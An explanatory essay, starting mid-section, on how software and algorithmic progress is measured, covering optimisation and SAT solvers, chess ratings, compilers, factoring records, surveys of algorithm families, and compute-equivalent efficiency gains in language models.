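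Benchmarks often handle this by counting an unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, or some multiple of it as a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried several such rules on the benchmark and got very different speed-ups from the same solvers (the yearly rates assume twenty years):

| Time limit | An unsolved problem counts as | Speed-up | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 | 20% |
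| 1 hour | 10 hours | 226 | 31% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 | 34% |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 1,374 | 44% |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1,647 | 45% |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 8,125 | 57% |

Depending on the rule used, software progressed at half the rate of Moore's law or well above it. Koch and colleagues conclude that a tester can produce any speed-up by including more problems that the old solvers can't finish and allowing more time. They therefore report the 50 and the 149 unsolved problems separately. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a looser estimate, a gain of roughly a thousandfold to a millionfold since the early 2000s, including hardware improvements.

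The choice of problems biases measured progress in both directions. Solver companies have tuned their products to the MIPLIB problems, which makes new solvers look better than they would on unfamiliar ones. Problems also tend to enter such collections because somebody found them hard, and hard problems have gained the most. But people avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so the collections contain too few of the problems that only future solvers will be able to solve. Koch and colleagues also see signs of diminishing returns, with each new idea helping a smaller share of problems, though every release still brought significant gains.

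### Twenty years of solvers against twenty years of hardware

In 2017, Bixby said that a modern solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a modern machine. He seems to have calculated this figure from his long series, so it has the same problems as the series. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this experiment for a different kind of problem, on real machines twenty years apart.

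A satisfiability (SAT) problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. For example, "A or B" and "not A or not B" both hold if A is true and B is false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a solver can't try them all. Older solvers guessed a value, followed its consequences and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, most solvers have also identified which combination of guesses caused each contradiction and added a condition that rules it out. In 2011 the reader who replied to Goertzel proposed solvers of this general kind as a test of software progress.

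Fichte and colleagues used three old solvers and three new ones, a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. They solved this many:

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
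| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software progress mattered at least as much as hardware progress.

The averages also show why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. The old solvers on the old machine solved 53 problems. Upgrading only the machine added 27 and upgrading only the solvers added 41, but upgrading both added 138. About half of the total gain required both upgrades, so it can't be credited to either one alone. A test on a modern machine, like the one by Koch and colleagues, counts this shared gain as software progress. Here, the new solvers solved 111 more problems than the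 old ones on the 2019 machine, but only 41 more on the 1999 machine.

Running old and new programs on the same machine can put some of them at a disadvantage, because they may have been written for different hardware. The solver MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the 2019 machine. On the 1999 machine, it solved fewer than the other new solvers did, and fewer even than siege solved on the 2019 machine. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Old programs can have the same problem on new machines. Koch and colleagues note that old code can't use newer processor instructions or additional cores, so a test on a modern machine may understate how good an old program was in its own time.

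A count of solved problems doesn't convert directly into a yearly rate. But if hardware became 20 to 40 times faster and software matched that gain, software improved by roughly 16 to 20 percent a year, close to the figure Koch and colleagues found for whole-number problems. The hardware range is in line with the factor of 20 they measured for a somewhat faster Pentium III.

This estimate also depends on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because a modern solver solved almost every problem in it within a second, and newer collections because many of the problems were too large for the old machine. They chose a set where both teams had a chance, which makes a close result more likely. They also couldn't get some well-known old solvers to run, and the source code of the solver siege seems to be lost.

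Their side experiment with solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth separates the effect of better ideas from that of better coding more clearly than the main contest does. Knuth had written his own versions of methods from several periods, all in the same style and without special hardware tricks. On the 2019 machine, his backtracking solver solved 4 problems and his solver that learns from contradictions solved 98. On the 1999 machine, they solved 6 and 31. Switching to the better method therefore helped far more than running the older one on hardware twenty years newer. However, adding a program that simplifies each problem beforehand raised the backtracking solver's score on the 2019 machine from 4 to 45.

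### Chess ratings and what they measure

Chess seems to point the other way. In January 2018 Ed Felten, writing for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, presented a chart of the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, even though computing power and, according to Felten, the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially.

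The ratings use the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is rated *d* points higher, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent. Each additional 400 points multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten.

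Elo is therefore a logarithmic unit, like bits per character. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts the improvement in chess programs at around 50 points a year over four decades. At that rate, a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent double about every 2.4 years, so Felten's chart is as good an example of exponential growth in odds as of linear growth in ratings.

The chart also mixes hardware with software, because the later programs ran on faster computers. To isolate the software gain, we can have two versions of a program play each other on identical computers with the same thinking time, and calculate the difference in rating points from the score. If we then increase the older version's time until the match is even, the ratio of the two thinking times expresses the same gain as a multiple of hardware speed.

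Converting between the two requires knowing how many rating points a faster computer adds. A chess program looks ahead by examining sequences of moves, and each additional move multiplies the number of positions. Doubling the speed therefore extends the search by only a fixed fraction of a move, and according to Grace, each doubling adds about the same number of points. Her estimates of the hardware contribution are very noisy, but consistent with about half of the total, or 25 points a year. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, as Felten assumes, each doubling adds about 37.5 points.

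On these assumptions, a new version that gains 100 points on the same computer scores 64 percent against its predecessor, which would need a computer about six times faster to match it. At 25 points a year, ten years of software progress adds 250 points. The newer program would then score 81 percent against the older one, which would need about a hundred times as much computing power to match it. This is equivalent to increasing computing power by 59 percent a year. But the conversion is very sensitive to how many points a doubling of computing power adds. If it adds 75, the same 250 points correspond to a computer only ten times faster, or 26 percent a year.

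Felten used the chart to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, then the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Intelligence would then grow roughly like *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. He claimed only that machine design might work this way, and that this possibility casts doubt on the idea that an explosion is inevitable.

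The argument depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of output. Grace suggests measuring output in the same unit as input when predicting whether self-improvement would feed on itself. If the input is computing power, the output is the computation that better software saves, and by that measure chess software may well have improved exponentially. Felten's point still holds for someone who wants better chess, since a program that needs a hundredth of the computation is not a hundred times better at the game.

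### Compilers

A compiler translates a program from the language the programmer wrote it in into instructions the processor can execute. Good compilers also optimise the program, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. Better compilers therefore speed up other software, but this progress has been slow. In the late 1990s Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed what people now call Proebsting's law, that advances in compilers double computing speed only every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year.

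Proebsting's argument compares the speed of a set of programs compiled by a modern compiler with its optimisations off and with them on. Using deliberately rough numbers, he assumed that the optimised versions run about four times faster and that researchers had been working on optimisation for about 36 years, which gives a doubling of speed every 18 years. The calculation assumes that a modern compiler with its optimisations off performs like one from before the research began, so it isn't strictly a comparison of old and new compilers.

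A comparison by Koch and colleagues provides a small test of Proebsting's law. They ran the 2000 and 2019 versions of CPLEX's method for problems about flows through networks, such as goods moving between warehouses. Both versions took exactly the same number of steps on all 16 test problems, so the code had probably not changed much. Under Proebsting's law, 19 years of better compilers should have made the later version about twice as fast, but Koch and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed on the same machine.

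This is only one piece of code, and it is hard for a compiler to speed up because its speed depends heavily on how quickly data arrives from memory. Koch and colleagues also believe that compilers improved a lot over the period. Still, the result makes it unlikely that compilers account for much of the 50-fold gain in whole-number problems. In the satisfiability test, Fichte and colleagues recompiled old solvers with a modern compiler wherever they had the source code, so most of the old solvers also benefited from newer compilers.

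A compiler has much less freedom than a solver. It has to preserve what the program does, and it generally can't recognise that a programmer has chosen a slow method and replace it with a different one. The solvers' largest gains came from such changes of method, which reduced hundreds of thousands of branches to a dozen. Proebsting suggested that researchers might achieve more by making programmers productive than by making compiled programs faster. Improving programmers' productivity is close to the kind of progress Goertzel had in mind.

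## Surveys of published algorithms

Researchers tend to run controlled comparisons on problems where they already know software has improved. Grötschel's 43,000-fold speed-up became famous for its size, so we can't infer the general rate of software progress from it. Two surveys cover many problems to try to estimate that rate.

### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for MIRI in 2013 to help forecast an intelligence explosion. If programs one day become the smartest minds, they may improve as quickly as they or people can improve algorithms. She looked at progress in satisfiability solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as Bixby's, and machine learning.

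She chose areas where progress is easy to measure, and warned that this probably made her estimates too optimistic. Developers work towards whatever the benchmark measures, and people publicise the cases that improved most. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective tests. Satisfiability solvers, for example, improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions on fixed hardware, but much faster in tests on problems chosen afterwards.

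Where old and new programs had run on the same machine, she could credit the whole gain to software. For games, she took the total gain and subtracted an estimate of what faster computers had added. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is an extra piece that the weaker player starts with as a handicap). In tests, doubling a Go program's computation added roughly 100 Elo points, and somewhat less with each further doubling. From this she estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress.

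For physics she relied on a 2004 report that argued for supporting large-scale simulation, and she thought it had probably used examples that showed fast progress. In one example, better methods made simulations of simple magnetic systems ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while computers became a thousand times faster. Those gains are equivalent to annual growth of 91 percent for software and 32 percent for hardware.

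Overall, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. This is most naturally read as a comparison of doublings, so if hardware doubles in speed every two years, software doubles every two to four years, or improves by 19 to 41 percent a year. AI Impacts (2017) repeated the estimate "with low confidence".

The estimate doesn't cover all six domains. Grace couldn't separate hardware from software in factoring, and in machine learning she saw steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences went from 90 percent accuracy in 1992 to 93.2 percent in 2008, although the tests weren't strictly comparable. The error rate fell by about a third over the same period. Grace wrote that "progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure".

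Software and hardware have improved at similar rates, which is a little suspicious. One explanation is that researchers always have ideas too slow to test, and faster computers let them test more. If that is right, algorithms that spread their work over many processors should keep improving quickly, while those that need one fast processor should improve more slowly, because single processors have lately improved much less. Grace's data don't show whether this explanation is right.

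### The proposal to add data compression

When MIRI released the report, some online readers wanted to add data compression. One noted that the Hutter Prize went back only to 2006 and used a single file, so a longer history would need results from the Calgary and Canterbury corpora. Ideally it would also include compressors from the 1960s and 1970s, if anyone could still run them.

Another reader objected that Shannon's bound rules out dramatic gains in compression. A third replied that the bound limits how small a file can get, but not how quickly a program can reach a given size. Someone answered that some methods already reach the bound in time proportional to the length of the file, so speed can't improve dramatically either, and the curve would be boring.

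That answer is correct only for extremely long files. A method that eventually reaches the bound can still be far from it after a gigabyte, and programs whose running time is proportional to file length can differ enormously in time per byte. On Mahoney's laptop, the time needed to compress the Calgary corpus to about 647,000 bytes fell 18-fold in six years. Grace could have included compression as another domain where progress was slow in one unit and fast in a different one.

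One reader asked why these six domains were natural ones to study. Another suggested that Grace had largely picked those with the most accessible data, and her own account is similar. The choice matters because other examples from the same discussion would have given a different result. On one benchmark, the Chrome browser of July 2012 ran JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, 134 times faster than the first version of Firefox had in September 2002, on the same hardware. That is an improvement of 65 percent a year, compared with 4 percent under Proebsting's law, which also concerns programs that translate code for a processor. Four large companies were competing to make JavaScript faster, and the early versions had plenty of room for improvement.

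### Factoring large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to produce it. Multiplying two long primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, and RSA encryption depends on this. In the 1970s, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* published an estimate that one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) reports that a project using computers borrowed over the internet factored it in 1994, after about eight months.

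The obvious way to factor a number is to try every divisor up to its square root, so every two extra digits make the work ten times longer. Modern methods look for squares instead. For example, 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Few numbers are this easy to factor, so since the 1920s mathematicians have combined several attempts that fail individually. To factor 2041, we can subtract it from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51, which leaves 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is, because each prime factor appears in it an even number of times. This gives two squares that differ by a multiple of 2041, from which a quick calculation produces the factors 13 and 157.

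To factor a long number, the program needs a huge supply of remainders whose prime factors are all small. The leading method of 1980, which used continued fractions, tested the candidates one by one. In 1981 Carl Pomerance realised that a program could find suitable remainders much faster. If 7 divides the remainder for one value of *x*, it also divides the remainders for *x* + 7, *x* + 14 and so on, so the program can mark all of these without testing each one. His method, the quadratic sieve, reduced the expected number of steps for factoring a number *n* from about exp(√(2 ln *n* ln ln *n*)) to about exp(√(ln *n* ln ln *n*)).

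For a 100-digit number, the second formula gives about two million times fewer steps. But the steps the old method needs for a 50-digit number are enough for the new one to factor an 89-digit number, less than a twofold gain in length.

The number field sieve, which John Pollard first proposed in 1988 for numbers of a special form, later replaced the quadratic sieve. Its formula is exp(1.92 (ln *n*)^(1/3) (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)), which grows more slowly still. These were the approximate limits or records for numbers without a special form:

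| Year | Digits | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | about 20 | |
| 1980 | about 50 | continued fractions |
| 1990 | 116 | quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve |
| 1996 | 130 | number field sieve |
| 1999 | 140 | number field sieve |
| 2009 | 232 | number field sieve |
| 2019 | 240 | number field sieve |
| 2020 | 250 | number field sieve |

Grace put the factoring record at 222 digits and its growth at 5.5 digits a year. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* later corrected the record to 232 digits and the average growth since 1970 to 4.5 digits a year, including the years up to 2017 in which nobody broke the record. The record grew by about six digits a year from 1988 to 2009, but by only 18 digits over the next decade, so progress measured in digits was roughly linear and then slowed.

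Hardware makes these figures hard to interpret. The computation used for a record rose about 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010, while computing power per dollar rose perhaps 100,000-fold. AI Impacts didn't estimate software's share of the progress, but suggested calculating how the computation should grow with the number of digits and using that to remove the effect of hardware.

We can roughly estimate how much better methods have reduced the work of factoring large numbers. According to the formula for the quadratic sieve, factoring a 232-digit number takes about 240 million times as many steps as factoring a 116-digit one. The 2009 record, for a 232-digit number, used only about 10,000 times as much computation as the 1990 record, for a 116-digit number, so better methods had reduced the work by a factor of about 24,000. Over 19 years, that is about 70 percent a year, well above Moore's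 law. But the formula is only approximate, and the gain was much smaller for shorter numbers. At 130 digits, the number field sieve took about 15 percent of the time the quadratic sieve would have needed, a speedup of less than seven times.

Some of the progress came from using the same method better. When Lenstra, Leyland and colleagues factored a 140-digit number in 1999, it took about half the time they would have expected from the 130-digit record, which had also used the number field sieve. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner test with a related problem, the discrete logarithm. The task is to find which power of one number leaves a given remainder after division by a large prime. The paper's new record was about 2.25 times harder than the one from 2016, according to the formula. On the same type of processor,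 the stage requiring the most computation would have taken a single core 3,100 years, compared with about 4,000 for the older record. The new software therefore needed about a third of the computation for equivalent work.

That gain took about three years, so it amounts to roughly 40 percent a year. Boudot and colleagues achieved it by choosing the program's settings carefully and using techniques that specialists already knew. The formula for the number field sieve stayed the same, so a survey of formulas alone would have missed the improvement.

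### How a formula becomes a yearly rate

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, did look at formulas, which let them cover far more problems than Grace. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 "families" of algorithms, each made up of different methods for the same problem. They included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. By this definition, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

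Sorting a list shows how the measure works. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and needs about *n*² steps for *n* items. Merge sort repeatedly divides the list in half, then merges the pieces in order. It takes about log₂ *n* rounds of merging, each with about *n* steps, or about *n* log₂ *n* steps in total.

Sherry and Thompson divided the old number of steps by the new one and converted the resulting speed-up into a yearly rate, as in the solver comparisons. If the change from *n*² to *n* log₂ *n* took 30 years, for example, it gives these results:

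| | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps at *n*² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Steps at *n* log₂ *n* | about 10,000 | about 20 million |
| Speed-up | 100 | 50,000 |
| Yearly rate over 30 years | 17% | 43% |

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's study, estimates that processors have improved about 50,000-fold since 1978, which is 32 percent a year over the 39 years to 2017. The same algorithmic discovery therefore yields a smaller improvement than hardware on a list of a thousand items and a larger one on a list of a million.

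The results for all the families they could compare depend just as heavily on size:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Nearly half of the families barely improved at any of the three sizes, in some cases because the first algorithm was already as good as possible. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In the earlier draft, with 128 families, the shares that improved faster than hardware were 17, 30 and 45 percent, so the findings don't depend much on which families are included. Both lists come from the same 57 textbooks, though, and textbook problems may not be typical of the work that computers do.

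The 14 percent are mostly problems where the first method took exponential time, in which each extra item multiplies the work. One example is finding the best arrangement of a search tree, a structure for looking up entries quickly. If trying every arrangement takes 2ⁿ steps, a tree with 100 entries needs about 10³⁰ steps. In 1971 Hu and Tucker published a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps, or fewer than 700 for 100 entries, a reduction that no plausible improvement in hardware could have matched.

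These rates can make progress look much steadier than it was. One example is the problem of finding the run of adjacent numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first solution, from 1977, took *n*³ steps for a list of *n* numbers. Solutions that took *n*² and *n* log *n* steps followed within two years, and one that took *n* steps followed in 1982. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement in five years. No further improvement in the formula is possible, since any method has to read the whole list. Averaged over the years from 1977 to 2021, the gain is 87 percent a year, though all of it came by 1982.

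Improvements have also become less common. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits, the remaining improvements were harder to find, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

### Gains that exist only on paper

A better formula doesn't always make a faster program, because the formulas leave out constant factors. A method that takes a million times *n* steps counts as better than one that takes *n*², even though it is slower for any problem with fewer than a million items. The best-known example is matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers. According to Sherry and Thompson, nobody appears to have implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because their constants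 are too large.

To find out whether this is common, they counted the steps, including the constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. The results were nearly identical to those from the formulas alone, which is fairly good evidence that most of the gains they measured are real reductions in work. But they couldn't count the steps for the remaining families, and they acknowledge that complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants. Step counts also don't measure running time. The ellipsoid method for linear programs, for instance, was never fast in practice despite its guarantee.

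Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve from a theoretical argument about the number of steps, without running any experiments. He thought he had been lucky, writing that methods invented this way usually turn out too awkward to compete. Even the successful ones can take years to prove useful. He worked out the formula for the general number field sieve in 1989, before anyone knew how to make the method work for ordinary numbers, and the sieve didn't take the factoring record until 1996.

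The formulas also poorly predicted how much faster the number field sieve would be. If we ignore their unknown correction terms, it should have taken 77 percent of the quadratic sieve's time to factor a 130-digit number, but it actually took 15 percent. Boudot and colleagues warn that these terms can easily hide a real speed-up or slowdown.

Formulas can understate progress too. When an exponential algorithm is replaced by one that is still exponential but less steep, Sherry and Thompson usually count no improvement, because large problems remain impossible in the worst case. All known satisfiability solvers are still exponential in the worst case, so this measure shows no progress. Yet the new solvers in Fichte and colleagues' test solved more than twice as many problems as the old ones on the same modern machine. Practical problems are often much easier than the worst case, and programmers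 have become very good at exploiting that.

### Why there is no typical rate

Rates of improvement vary so much between families that any single rate of software progress is misleading. Three figures from the same data show the spread. The median rate for problems with a million items is 15 percent a year. If 14 percent of families improve by at least 1,000 percent a year, the arithmetic average is at least 140 percent, even if the others do not improve at all. For nearly half of the families, the rate is best summarized as about zero.

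*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) combines patents, publications and machine-learning benchmarks into an index that grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate. Patents and publications alone double every ten years, compared with about two years for computing resources. But patent and publication counts measure activity more than performance, and benchmark scores also rise when researchers use more hardware, so the index's growth rate isn't a rate of software progress.

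The average also can't be used to predict how much faster a particular program will get, since most programs combine several algorithms. Suppose a program spends half its time sorting and the other half on a task whose algorithm hasn't improved. If the sorting becomes 100 times faster, the program becomes only about twice as fast. It then spends 99 percent of its time on the part that didn't improve, so speeding up the sorting further would make almost no difference.

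## Statistical estimates from AI models and research effort

AI researchers score language models by their test loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each token of text it hasn't been trained on. The Calgary contest measured nearly the same quantity, except that test loss doesn't include the size of the model.

Language models' test losses fall slowly, much like compression records. But researchers usually convert these losses into compute-equivalent gains, and by that measure the models seem to improve several-fold a year. The underlying measurements are of the same kind as Mahoney's, although the result sounds like the opposite of what he found.

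### From bits to computation

Suppose last year's training method produces a model that needs 1.00 bits per character. With twice the computation it would need 0.98, and with four times 0.96, so each doubling saves 0.02 bits. This year's method needs 0.97 bits with the original amount of computation. To match it, the old method would need 1.5 doublings, or 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much computation, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2.8.

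A compressed file would have shrunk by only 3 percent. If the same improvement happens every year, the loss in bits falls linearly, from 1.00 to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91, while the saving in computation grows exponentially, to factors of 2.8, 8 and 23.

In general, the gain is 2^(d/s), where *d* is the number of bits that the new method saves at equal computation and *s* is the number that doubling the computation saves. If a doubling saved 0.03 bits in the example, the gain would be 2, and if it saved 0.01 bits, the gain would be 8. Software therefore appears to improve faster when extra computation helps less. Most of the uncertainty in the published estimates comes from *s*, because nobody has trained old methods with the amounts of computation now in use.

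### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown avoided the conversion by fixing the result and counting the computation needed to reach it. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), they trained open-source image-recognition programs until each matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation than in 2012, an improvement of 72 percent a year. In translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 program with 61 times less computation, an improvement of almost fourfold a year.

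Progress in the same field can look slow when measured in other units. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits. With modern training techniques and a model of the original size, he cut its error rate by 60 percent, equivalent to a fall of 2.7 percent a year over 33 years.

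Their own study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of newspaper text. They fitted an equation of this kind to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of training text. The full equation adds an entropy floor, but they mostly left it out because their data were too poor to estimate it, and they found that it hardly changed the result. They assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more text, and that "effective" model size and "effective" text each grow by a constant percentage per year. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective computation is the sum of these two rates. For example, if effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective text every 12 months, effective computation doubles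 every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year, compared with 1.4-fold for Moore's law.

The equation assumes exponential progress, so the fit provides little evidence about whether progress was exponential. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether the rate changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced speed-up only when they split the data at 2017, and they had too few models to rule out smaller changes.

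They also extrapolated the rate to a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half that large. Over the same years, developers increased the computation used to train models about a millionfold. They estimate that this increase, through larger models and more training text, accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance, and that better methods account for the rest.

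The equation also assumes that every laboratory has software of the same quality in a given year. If the laboratories with the most computation also had the best methods, the fit may attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. After an update to the data, the confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

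### Why recent estimates are higher

Companies now train language models to write programs and solve mathematical problems, and test loss doesn't measure these skills well. Benchmarks do, but most are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each of 179 models a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, chosen to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

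On this scale, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. To find software's share, Ho, Denain and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data, so comparing their scores isolates the effect of computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). After subtracting this effect, they found that better software raised the capability of the best models by 0.297 units a year. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

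This is the same calculation as in the example with bits, and it is just as sensitive to the effect of extra computation. The second generation of Llama on its own gives a rate of 4-fold a year, and the third gives 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, reports much faster progress from a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach the score and each later model that matched it with less training computation than any before. He then fitted a line to these records. The training computation needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

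| Estimate | Period | Result held fixed | Yearly fall in training computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy in recognising images | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on fixed texts | about 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | Combined benchmark capability of the best models | 6-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks, for any model | 16- to 60-fold |

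Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how much less computation someone needs to repeat what another developer has already done. The other two studies of language models try to estimate how much improved methods would help a developer at the frontier, who has no existing model to learn from. Catching up should be easier, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation. Distillation saves computation for the developer who comes second, but the 3 percent excludes the computation that the field first had to use to train the larger model.

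Scher's method is also sensitive to individual models. The lines for different scores fall at rates from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One of the steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the computation. The drop came from Grok 3 using far more computation than it needed, not from a tenfold improvement in methods within a week. Errors in estimating computation also tend to inflate the result, because a model whose computation is underestimated looks like a new record. Scher reports that two such mistakes in an early version raised the result to 200-fold.

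Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted this and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, though he considered the method unreliable because its results varied widely. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher expected the computation needed for one particular score to fall 20-fold, and Shah about 13-fold.

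In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who was lead author on both studies that bear his name, gives his best guess as 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his guess might vary from day to day. Almost all of that range is faster than Moore's law, but it is too wide to show whether the rate has been constant.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

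Ho himself finds a rate of 10-fold a year hard to believe over long periods. It implies a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose designs don't look that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the missing gains experimentally. They trained small language models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same loss.

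Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of network before the Transformer. Several improvements apparently solve the same problem, so a developer who has already adopted one gains less from adding another.

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, by contrast, saved more computation as models grew. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computation typical of leading models in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text also helps more at larger scale, and they estimate that it had saved another 3.7-fold by 2023. Their estimate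 of the total saving from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the Transformer and the better rule account for 88 percent of that total.

An estimate of yearly software progress can depend on the baseline model. If everyone had stopped inventing new methods in 2018 but kept training larger Transformers, each year's model would have been further ahead of what an LSTM could do with the same computation. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would therefore have found steady progress in software. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models with one modern design improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but keeps a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

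As in Sherry and Thompson's survey, the yearly rate depends on the size of the problem. A company that trains an enormous Transformer benefits from the combination of better software and a bigger computer. Someone with a small budget benefits much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training with 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20 in total, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over ten years.

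The estimates for large models are much less certain than those for small ones. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to more than 100,000 times as much computation. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in training after the first stage. According to Ho, models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, so larger scale cannot explain recent progress.

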